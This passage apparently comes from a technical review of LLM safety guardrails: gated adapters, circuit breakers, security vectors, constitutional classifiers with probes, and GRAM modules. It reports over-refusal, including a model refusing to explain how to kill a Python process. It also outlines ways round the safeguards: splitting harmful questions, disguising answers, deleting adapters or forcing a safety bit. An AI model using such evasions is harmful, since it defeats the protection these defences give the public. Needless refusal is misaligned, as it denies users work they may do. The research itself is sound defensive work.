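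In 2026, amateur researchers proposed more literal versions on internet forums. One proposal would damp an unwanted internal feature only when it passes a threshold, but the test used one small model and 60 exam questions. *Zero-Shot Alignment* describes an adapter between the last layer of a small frozen model, Phi-2, and its output head. The adapter has two opposed attention heads, one to amplify what the model is attending to and one to pick up what it is discarding. With random, untrained weights, it gave a warning signal on 14 of 17 steps in a scenario where the model cut power to vulnerable people. The post gives no false-alarm rate for a matching harmless scenario, and it suggests that the adapter surfaces something already latent in the base model. That could fully explain the result. In the toy model from the first section, the harmful request has the state (2, 1) and the soup request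 has (4, 0). Arbitrary weights of 0.3 and −0.8 turn these into −0.2 and 1.2, so an untrained part can separate the two requests because their states already differ.

### A side network that adjusts the scores

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, a project at Apple, ran the safety module alongside the base model. The module reads the base model's hidden states but writes nothing back into them. The two meet only at the end, where each supplies a score for every possible next token:

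p(next token) = softmax(λ × base scores + (1 − λ) × adapter scores)

The mixing weight λ runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the adapter has no effect. Suppose the base model's scores for "comply" and "refuse" are (2, 1), and the adapter's are (−1, 2). With λ at 0.5, the mixture is (0.5, 1.5), which gives a 73% chance of refusal, between the base model's 27% and the adapter's 95%. A developer can therefore change the strength of the safety training without retraining.

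The team tried several adapters. The smallest was a miniature version of the base model that ran in parallel with it and read its states at every layer. This adapter wrote poor text when it had to produce the whole answer itself, so an improved version learned to correct the base model's scores instead. Another adapter copied the base model's last two layers and trained only the copies, which is late-layer fine-tuning with the original layers kept alongside them.

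The base model was Zephyr-7B, which follows instructions well but has had no explicit safety training. The adapters were trained with DPO on Anthropic's preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. A further adapter, a classifier trained on the labelled prompts in AEGIS2.0, served as the gate. It set λ to 1 for prompts it classified as safe and, in the results below, to 0 for the rest. Because the base model's states don't change, both adapters can use them in a single pass.

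MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10. A lower StrongREJECT score means safer responses, and the JailbreakBench column gives the safety rate on another set of harmful requests.

| Version | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7.07 | 51.2% | 0.58 | 15% | None |
| LoRA, always on | 6.37 | 46.0% | 0.04 | 66% | None |
| Copied last two layers, gated | 7.07 | 50.2% | 0.11 | 55% | Under 8% |
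| Improved miniature network, gated | 6.89 | 48.7% | 0.04 | 74% | Under 2% |

The copied layers also did well without a gate. When active for every prompt, they cut the StrongREJECT score by 86% and kept 92% of the MT-Bench score, compared with 93% and 90% for ordinary LoRA. This is good evidence that training two late layers can add much of the safety behaviour that a model lacks. However, Krishna and colleagues didn't train two copied middle layers for comparison, so the result provides little evidence about whether late layers are the best choice.

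The miniature network's 0.04 is weaker evidence of safety because it may partly reflect bad writing. StrongREJECT gives low ratings to useless answers as well as refusals, which the researchers say helped their earliest version. With λ at 0, the miniature network answers flagged prompts without using the base model's scores, and its general quality was much worse in that setting.

MT-Bench and MMLU do not test for over-refusal. The unchanged MT-Bench score for the copied layers suggests that the gate rarely fires during ordinary conversation, but questions that merely sound dangerous are harder to classify. Similar classifiers on four other base models scored 0.93 or 0.94 on AEGIS2.0, where 0.5 is chance.

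### CLEAR: an adapter with a dial

Krishna and colleagues suggested replacing their on-off switch with a smooth function of the classifier's estimate. *CLEAR* (2026) does something similar inside the model. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes a layer's calculation from Wh to Wh + ΔWh. CLEAR multiplies the addition by a risk score g between 0 and 1:

h becomes Wh + gΔWh

In the toy model, the gate's value g scales the adapter's update of (−3, +1). For the harmful request, a g of 0.9 changes the scores from (2, 1) to (−0.7, 1.9) and raises the chance of refusal to 93%. For the soup request, a g of 0.05 leaves the scores at (3.85, 0.05) and the chance of a wrong refusal at about 2%. At full strength, the same adapter would refuse the soup request half the time. But if g is only 0.3 for the harmful request, the chance of refusal is 55%.

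CLEAR first runs the prompt through the frozen model with the adapter off. It averages hidden states from three middle and later layers and passes the result to a small network, the gate, which outputs the adapter strength g. The model then processes the prompt again and writes the answer with the adapter on, using the same g for every adapted matrix and every token. The adapters have rank 8 and are in the attention layers.

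The training data come from WildJailbreak, a collection of plain and disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless. CLEAR used 261,559 examples, about half of them safe. The adapter learned only from the harmful prompts, each paired with a safe answer. The gate learned to classify all of them, with an extra penalty for each pair of one unsafe and one safe prompt:

penalty = max(0, m − (g for the unsafe prompt − g for the safe prompt))

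If the required gap m is 0.7, scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give a penalty of 0.2. The refinements to the gate's training reduced both kinds of error. When the gate was trained with only a simple classification loss, Gemma-2-2B followed 3.25% of harmful requests and refused 14.4% of harmless ones, compared with 0% and 9.6% for the full method.

The table compares CLEAR with full fine-tuning and an always-on LoRA adapter, all trained on the same data. The harmful requests come from HarmBench and the harmless ones from XSTest.

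| Model and method | Harmful followed | Harmless refused | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| LoRA, always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0% | 5.2% | 38.1% | 55.5% |
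| LoRA, always on | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% | 54.5% |
| CLEAR | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% | 55.4% |

In Llama, the gate saved most of the mathematical ability that the always-on methods lost, but it didn't save any of the general knowledge that MMLU measures. In Gemma, it doubled the rate of over-refusal. The HarmBench requests also seem to have contained no jailbreaks, so the near-zero rates are for the easiest kind of harmful request.

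It is unclear how much the gate contributed in four Qwen models. Average g was only 0.09 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones in the smallest model and 0.24 higher in the largest, so the adapter must have run at fairly similar average strengths on both kinds of prompt. Yet harmful compliance fell to 2% or less in every model, and mathematics scores barely changed. Unless the gate scored mathematics questions much lower than the other safe prompts, the adapter probably did little damage to these models even when it was on.

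Attacks that made small, deliberate changes to Gemma's hidden states succeeded less often against CLEAR than against LoRA. Success rates at the embedding, middle and final layers were 0%, 7.1% and 18.4% for CLEAR, compared with 54%, 48% and 31% for LoRA. However, CLEAR had an extra defence in this test, which pulled suspicious states back towards typical harmless ones more strongly when g was high. The result therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of the gated adapter.

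Training CLEAR on Llama took about five hours on one GPU, as long as full fine-tuning and nearly two hours longer than plain LoRA. It needed less than half the memory of full fine-tuning. The gate has only about 664,000 weights in Gemma and 2.1 million in Llama, but it adds another pass over each prompt.

Scoring risk only once per prompt can miss danger that appears later in the answer. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a method for models that read images as well as text, checks the risk again at every token. A simple classifier reads the final hidden state, and if the risk passes a threshold, a safety adapter switches on from the next token. It stays on for a fixed number of tokens, and the count restarts whenever the risk is still high. The adapter was trained on half-finished unsafe answers that continue with a phrase such as "I should stop here" and then something safe. Qi and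 colleagues recommended this kind of recovery partway through an answer. The classifier can trigger the adapter only after the model has computed the current token, so it needs to detect risk slightly early.

### Safe Transformer: one bit that decides

A risk score like CLEAR's leaves the model's behaviour between two extremes, whereas *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reduces the decision to a single bit, s. It inserts a new block halfway up the small 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The block reads the whole prompt and sets s to 1 (safe, answer) or 0 (unsafe, refuse). It also adds some random bits, which mainly affected style and wording. The upper layers read s and the random bits together through extra attention.

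Training had two stages. In the first, the block learned to distinguish 18,000 ordinary instructions from 18,000 prompts that had drawn at least one unsafe answer from a model, while everything else stayed frozen. In the second, the team paired each of 9,000 ordinary instructions with two answers, a helpful one for s = 1 and a stock refusal such as "I cannot help with that" for s = 0. Since the prompt was the same in both cases, only the bit determined which answer was correct. LoRA adapters in the upper half learned to produce the answer that matched the bit, while the lower half stayed frozen.

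Feng and colleagues report near-zero attack success of 0 to 0.7%, a range that fits two of their three benchmarks, DangerousQA and CatQA. On the third, AdversarialQA, success ranged from 0% to 20.4% depending on how the team worded the requests. The average over all the tests was about 2.2%, down from 24.1% for the original model. The 20.4% came from adding a suffix to each request, and an ordinary fine-tuned model did better on that test, at 5.8%. The abstract mentions "safety fine-tuning baselines", but this comparison model had trained only on helpful answers, so it was a weak baseline in most of the other tests.

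The low attack rates came with severe over-refusal. The model answered only about 32% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 94.8% for the original, and refused even to explain how to kill a Python process. Feng and colleagues blame a cautious classifier and narrow training data. The safe and unsafe prompts also came from different datasets, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart. SafeSwitch's matched rewrites reduce this risk.

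Accuracy also fell from 36.1% to 24.0% on GSM8K and from 46.2% to 41.7% on MMLU. Feng and colleagues point out that their training data contained no mathematics. However, a model fine-tuned on the same helpful answers without the new block scored 33.6% on GSM8K, so the block and the training that went with it probably caused most of the loss.

The bit itself controls refusal very well. With the bit forced to 0, the model refused every XSTest question. With it forced to 1, the model answered 95.2% of the harmless questions and refused 39.0% of the harmful ones, close to the original model's 94.8% and 42.0%. Anyone who can set the bit can therefore still get the harmful answers the original model could give.

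### Circuit breakers, an always-on precursor

The best-known adapter of this kind has no gate at all. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained LoRA adapters to redirect a model's hidden states whenever it processes harmful text. For harmful text the loss is

max(0, cosine similarity between the old state and the new state)

and for harmless text it is the distance between the two states. If the toy model's old state is (2, 1), a new state of (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.99 and still incurs nearly the full penalty. A new state of (−1, 2) is at right angles to the old one, so the penalty disappears. In the toy model that state happens to mean refusal. In a real one, the redirected state may just lead to incoherent text, which is why the team counted unusually garbled replies as refusals.

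Circuit breakers are an early-and-middle-layer method, with adapters in layers 0 to 20 of a 32-layer model and the loss applied to layers 10 and 20. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU. Averaged over plain requests and nine attacks, harmful compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral.

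Probes achieved some of this benefit without redirecting the model's representations. The team trained them on the same data and stopped the answer when a probe flagged any token. At about the same rate of over-refusal, the better probe reduced harmful compliance in Llama to 6.8% on five of the tests, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. However, the probe's test was easier because the attackers didn't know about it.

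Later tests have found circuit breakers much less robust than first reported. Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler's *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) found that the original evaluation had overestimated robustness to attacks that need access to the model's internals. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested circuit breakers on 100 prompts from an automated attack and found that they raised the share of safe answers from 44% to 74% in Mistral but lowered it from 84% to 65% in Llama-3. In *CLEAR*'s tests, they reduced Llama-3's compliance with HarmBench requests from 32.3% to 15.5%.

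Side effects have stayed fairly small. *CLEAR* reports an over-refusal rate of 2.4% with circuit breakers and 2.8% without. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) used a harder test and found rates of 16.5% to 27.0% across four models. In three of them, circuit breakers had the lowest rate of the defences compared. In *AnchorRep* (2026), a version retrained from the official recipe lost 0.18 points on MT-Bench, while the released version scored 0.76 points above the original model. The paper does not explain this gain. Most of these retests come from papers that promote a rival defence, whose developers may have tuned circuit breakers less carefully than their own methods. Still, it would be unwise to cite the 2024 attack figures as the method's current level of protection.

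### Security vectors: a harmful module used only in training

The modules described so far are meant to make the model safer while it runs. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained a module to be harmful and attached it only during fine-tuning. They call such modules security vectors.

The trick works because a model learns from its errors. When training raises the score of a target token, the strength of the push is

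1 − p(target token)

Suppose a customer fine-tunes the safe toy model on harmful answers. The model gives "comply" a probability of 5%, so the push towards compliance is 0.95. If an attached module has already raised that probability to 99%, the push is only 0.01, and the example barely changes the model's own weights. Removing the module afterwards also removes the harmful behaviour.

The module learned from 100 harmful examples. A KL penalty kept its output on unrelated text close to the original model's, so that the model could still learn from ordinary data. The table gives the share of the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to harmful requests that got the worst harmfulness score, averaged over three test sets.

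| Fine-tuning data | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| A new question-answering task | 4% | 0% |
| The new task and 1,000 harmful examples | 54% | 0% |

In the last row, the model trained with the module answered 100% of the new task's questions exactly, so the protection didn't interfere with learning. The module helped much less with the plain Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, because security vectors can stop a model from learning new harmful behaviour but can't supply refusals it never had. Fine-tuning that model on general instructions gave a worst-score rate of 18% without the module and 12% with it.

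The results are striking for a method that needs so little compute, though the harmful examples used for the module came from the same collection as those in the table. Zhou and colleagues removed overlapping examples, but a customer's harmful data could still look quite different. The module must also be present during training, so it suits a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers but offers no protection once people can train the weights on their own machines.

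### When the gate errs or someone deletes the part

| Design | Where it acts | What triggers it | If the trigger misses harm | If someone with the weights deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangled Safety Adapters | Final token scores | A classifier on the prompt | The base model answers alone | The base model remains |
| CLEAR | Attention in the layers | One risk score per prompt | The adapter stays weak for the whole answer | The base model remains |
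| SafeRI | Selected layers | A risk score at every token | The base model continues until a later token raises the score | The base model remains |
| Safe Transformer | From the middle layers up | A safety bit | The model answers much as the original would | Setting the bit to 1 is enough |
| Circuit breakers | Layers 0 to 20 | Nothing, as they are always on | Not applicable, though redirection can fail | The earlier model remains |
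| Security vectors | Training only | The developer attaches them | The model can learn from the harmful data | Deletion after training is the plan |

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the module learned to do. Krishna and colleagues trained theirs on preferences about helpfulness as well as harm, so a wrongly flagged question may still get a useful answer of somewhat lower quality. Safe Transformer's upper layers were trained only on refusals when the bit was 0, so a false alarm always produces a refusal. CLEAR's adapter and SafeSwitch's refusal head were both trained only on harmful prompts, but CLEAR's adapter has a weaker effect when the risk score is middling.

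A missed request matters less if the base model can refuse on its own. Suppose a gate misses 10% of harmful requests and the module stops all the rest. If the base model follows 32% of harmful requests, as Llama-3 did in the CLEAR tests, about 3% get through. If it follows 85%, close to Zephyr's rate on JailbreakBench, 8.5% get through. These figures optimistically assume that the gate and the base model fail independently. Both rely on the same hidden states, so a disguised request that gets past the gate may well get past the base model too. In the worst case, all of the missed requests, or 10% of the total, get through.

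Deletion is the harder problem. A developer can merge an always-on LoRA adapter into the original weights, so that it is at least not a separate file. A gated adapter can't be merged this way because g changes with every prompt, so it remains a separate component that a user can easily find and leave out. Feng and colleagues criticise SafeSwitch because an attacker can remove its external probe, and they built their bit into the network to avoid this. But anyone with the weights can set that bit to 1, so it is hardly more secure, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system would need access controls.

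Merging also offers little protection when the original model is public. In experiments on a model with a hidden ability, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found that redirecting hidden states left the ability in place, and that removing the adapter restored the earlier model. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites evaluations in which existing safeguards for downloadable models degrade under further fine-tuning.

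Like other forms of suppression, these modules make most sense on a company's own servers, where the company can detach and replace a faulty gate without retraining the model. Once the company publishes the weights, users can remove the module, and the harm they can then do depends on the base model's own safety training. If the module instead held the dangerous knowledge, as in GRAM, removing it would remove the knowledge too.

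## A last-layer classifier that blocks instead of retraining the model

A blocking classifier only has to detect a harmful request, while the gated modules in the previous section also have to make the model answer it differently. When the classifier flags a request, other software stops the answer or sends the request to a weaker model, and the main model's weights stay the same.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first built such classifiers as separate language models. It trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to the computation required. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested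 whether a retrained copy of the main model's last layer could do the same job with less computation.

### Branching off before the last layer

The main model processes the prompt as usual until just before the last layer, where the computation splits in two. The original last layer continues generating the answer, while a retrained copy of it uses the same hidden states to classify the prompt. The copy's output doesn't feed back into the main model, so retraining the copy can't make the model worse at mathematics or more likely to refuse. Developers can also patch the classifier without retraining the main model. Sparrow's rule model similarly shared its lower layers with the dialogue model, and Cunningham and colleagues cite Sparrow as a precedent.

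A language model's last layer normally helps to predict words, so the team framed labelling as word prediction. They added a passage after the prompt asking whether the conversation contained information that could enable biological harm. The passage ended partway through a reply, which the copy learned to continue with "harmful" or "not". The main model also has to process this passage, which can slightly delay the start of its answer.

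The training set had about 70,000 prompts. Half were attempts to get information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote them all from a constitution, and the team altered them with jailbreak templates, ciphers and translations.

About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, some disguised in ways that were not in the classifier's training data. The other 2,500 came from people who had earlier tried to break Anthropic's defences and had drawn a harmful response from the model. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, which has many innocent questions that sound dangerous, so false alarms should be more common in this test than in ordinary use.

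### Scoring at low false-alarm rates

A classifier gives each prompt a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for blocking. The usual summary measure, AUROC, averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. Most of that range is irrelevant to a company that won't accept blocking even one harmless prompt in ten.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore used only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. If a classifier catches 60% of harmful prompts in the first range and 90% in the second, its average is 75%. On an ordinary scale, the average would be 87%, because the second range is ten times as wide and the weaker performance at low false-alarm rates would barely lower it.

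### One retrained layer against sixteen

The team compared the retrained layer with separate classifiers of several sizes and with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. They report the computation each method needs as a share of the main model's. The figures for the retrained layer and the two probes that need the least computation are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design secret.

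| Method | Added cost | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average hidden state | 0.1% | Worse than one costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after the added question | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as one costing 25% |

Cunningham and colleagues say in their summary that the single layer outperforms the 25% classifier, but in their detailed results they describe the two as similar. The single layer also came quite close to a fully retrained version of the main model.

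Any gain from retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of only the last one was smaller than the variation between training runs. In the trlX experiments, by contrast, training only the last two layers limited the reward a model could reach. The team always retrained a block of layers ending at the last one, so they didn't test whether a branch with retrained middle layers would have done better.

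The partly retrained classifiers had much higher error on data like their training set than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance. They seem to have fitted the training examples less closely but generalised better to unfamiliar jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the larger model underneath. They also note that longer training could have improved the small separate classifiers, so the comparison may overstate the single layer's advantage.

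The two cheapest probes differ in how they handle long prompts. Averaging the hidden states over a whole prompt drowns out a short dangerous passage. The moving-average probe instead scores every token and updates a running value:

new average = 0.5 × score of this token + 0.5 × old average

The prompt's final score is the highest value the average reaches. If the average is 0.02 and the next four tokens each score 0.95, the average rises to 0.89, no matter how much harmless text surrounds those tokens.

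Nobody had attacked any of these classifiers directly. The 2,500 test prompts came from attacks on Claude 3.5 models that had other defences, while the new classifiers ran on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. The researchers call for testing under direct attack before anyone relies on the results.

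### Why detecting harm takes less than changing an answer

In the toy model, the earlier layers produce different states for the harmful request and the request for a soup recipe, so a classifier at the last layer only has to detect that difference.

A last layer that changes behaviour starts with the same two states as the classifier, but its task is harder. It must produce a sensible refusal in one case and leave the recipe intact in the other, over hundreds of tokens. A classifier only gives one label per prompt, so it doesn't need to be able to write a recipe.

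There is good evidence that information about harmfulness is usually still available at the last layer. In early tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that linear probes stayed accurate right up to the final layer, which is why they tried retraining so few layers. Cao and colleagues could still read harmfulness from models that had largely stopped refusing. In the depth experiments, training the last four layers often changed whether a model used the words of a refusal without making it give real help with something harmful. That is a weakness in a method for changing behaviour, but this classifier only has to choose between "harmful" and "not".

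Blocking with a last-layer classifier and retraining the model differ in degree. Krishna and colleagues made Zephyr much safer with copies of its last two layers, and no experiment has trained the same last layer on the same data for both blocking and retraining. A late classifier also can't detect harm that the earlier layers didn't represent, and it may miss disguised requests, as SafeSwitch's probe did.

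### What two stages cost

A cheap classifier can also decide which prompts deserve a more expensive check. The average cost for a harmless prompt is

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage forwards. The formula ignores harmful prompts because they should be a tiny part of real traffic. If the retrained layer costs 4.25% and forwards 5% of harmless prompts to a second classifier as expensive as the main model, the total is 4.25% + 0.05 × 100% = 9.25%. With the 0.1% probe as the first stage, it is 5.1%.

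The probe's advantage grows as the available compute shrinks. If the total is limited to 5% of the full-size classifier's compute, the retrained layer can forward only 0.75% of harmless prompts, while the probe can forward 4.9%. In the experiments, the retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the moving-average probe did better when the total had to stay below 5%. With either as the first stage, the system used less than a tenth of the full-size classifier's compute without a significant loss of accuracy.

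Some two-stage systems even did slightly better than the compute-heavy second classifier alone. The two stages made different mistakes, so the first filtered out some harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. This advantage may not hold against a determined attacker, who only needs to get a prompt past the weaker first stage to keep it from reaching the second.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

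Anthropic's next system kept the two stages but replaced the retrained layer with a linear probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with two kinds of attack that had beaten the original classifiers. Some attackers split a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces, such as functions scattered through a program, and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The original system checked prompts and answers separately, so it could miss the connection between them.

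The team replaced it with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which used about a third as much compute as the exchange classifier and forwarded roughly 10% of traffic to it. By the cost formula, the two stages together use 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger classifier's compute. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so the obvious next saving was to replace it with something that needs almost no compute.

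A linear probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe reading every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

Training such a probe to classify unfinished answers is difficult because two conversations may start with the same harmless words before one turns harmful. Each training label covers a whole conversation, so ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening. To avoid this, the team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position's error in proportion to e raised to the averaged score. A position with an averaged score of 3 gets about 148 times the weight of one at −2, so the probe learns mainly from the highest-scoring passages and can classify the opening as harmless with little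 penalty.

On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the probe that read all the layers missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did consistently worse. This is consistent with the success of the single retrained layer, which could combine information across tokens in complicated ways and worked on hidden states that had already incorporated the question about harm. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so it benefits more from reading other layers.

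In the final system, the probe scores every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on both scores, weighted almost equally. This combination worked better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did.

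The table compares the four designs. A "vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities found / attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
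| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, partly because it forwards only 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic. Anthropic presents it as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the first classifiers, but the team's rebuilt version of that older system refused only 0.073% of queries. Adding the probe greatly reduced the compute the system needed, but both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

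The evidence on robustness is limited, despite 1,736 hours of attempted attacks. No participant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The system also has the lowest vulnerability rate in the table, but that rate is based on one discovered vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the previous two-stage system's rate, the same number of attempts would be expected to produce fewer than two discoveries. Even at the oldest system's rate, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme, using automated tools, did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system.

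### Blocking in Claude Fable 5 and 5.1

By September 2026, Anthropic was using the same design against cyberattacks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic for cybersecurity content and sends what it flags to a separate classifier, which uses the probe's output along with its own to decide whether to block the request. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets a reply.

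The blocks have been much more noticeable than a refusal rate of 0.05% would suggest. Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it preferred many false alarms to delaying the model. By August 2026 it had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity blocks. Part of that reduction came from a decision to allow searches for software flaws, not from better detection.

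A separate classifier also makes it easier to respond to a new attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, in over 99% of cases, a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the models. This figure covers a known attack, which is easier to block than an unseen one.

Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from the model alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by splitting the task into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. A classifier can't flag a purpose that the conversation never reveals. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own, which would make these cases less serious.

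Automated attacks may be a bigger problem. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its automated system had matched or beaten the best human bounty submission on every question tested, against three generations of its biology classifiers. The system took one to two days, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic hasn't said how much dangerous detail these attacks extracted, but hours of human effort now look like a poor guide to how long a classifier would withstand attack.

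A blocker also works only on the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover contractors' chats.

The blocks leave the model's abilities intact. Anthropic offers the same weights to vetted users, with looser restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5.1. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser.

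## GRAM: putting dangerous knowledge in modules that can be switched off

A company could use data filtering, which means training a second model on data without the dangerous material, instead of blocking dangerous answers. But each further combination of permitted subjects would need another expensive training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get all the combinations from one run. AE Studio developed the method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), in collaboration with Anthropic.

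GRAM reverses the design of an inhibitory adapter, because the removable part contains the dangerous knowledge.

### How the training separates knowledge

GRAM adds several small modules to the MLP in every layer, one for each restricted subject. The original MLP becomes the "core". For a hidden state h,

MLP output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. During training the label on the text sets these switches, and afterwards the developer sets them according to what a user may access. Unlike the gates in SafeSwitch and CLEAR, these switches don't depend on the prompt.

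When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module predict the next token together. The error always updates the virology module, but it updates the general weights (the core, attention and embeddings) only some of the time. General text always updates the general weights. On some batches of general text, the training program also turns on a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

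Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from restricted text. This is a simplification, because in the main experiments the general weights also learned from 30% or 50% of the batches of restricted text.

### Children's stories

The first experiment used two million short synthetic stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, each got a module in a model with 26 million parameters. The team measured performance with a "compute ratio":

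compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well / that model's full training

Suppose an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. If GRAM without its alien module predicts alien stories as well as the ordinary model did at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. The table's last column shows the ratio after the team retrained each model on 128 passages from each removed topic.

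| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Filtered model with LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt, unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model that never saw the topic still scores 0.78, because the other stories teach it grammar and most of the vocabulary, so a ratio of 0.77 does not mean that removal was weak. Filtering is therefore the useful comparison, and GRAM matches it closely both before and after retraining, whereas MaxEnt recovered almost completely after retraining.

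The sample stories show the same thing. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and attributed the whirring to tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

Letting the general weights learn from restricted topics improves the model but weakens the separation. The ratio was 0.90 for general stories and 0.69 for removed topics when the general weights never learned from restricted topics. It rose to 0.97 and 0.89 when they always did, and retraining then brought the removed topics back to 0.97. A developer has to choose a setting between these extremes.

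### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second experiment trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Four restricted subjects added about 40 million tokens each: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a niche programming language that stood in for specialised code. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so a poor score on virology should reflect a lack of virology knowledge rather than an unfamiliar format. Each module had 49 million parameters.

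Averaged over five configurations (all four modules off, or only one on), GRAM performed similarly to models trained separately on filtered data. This was true for general text, for the subjects meant to be kept and for those meant to be removed. GRAM used the same computation as one ordinary training run, while filtering needed five runs.

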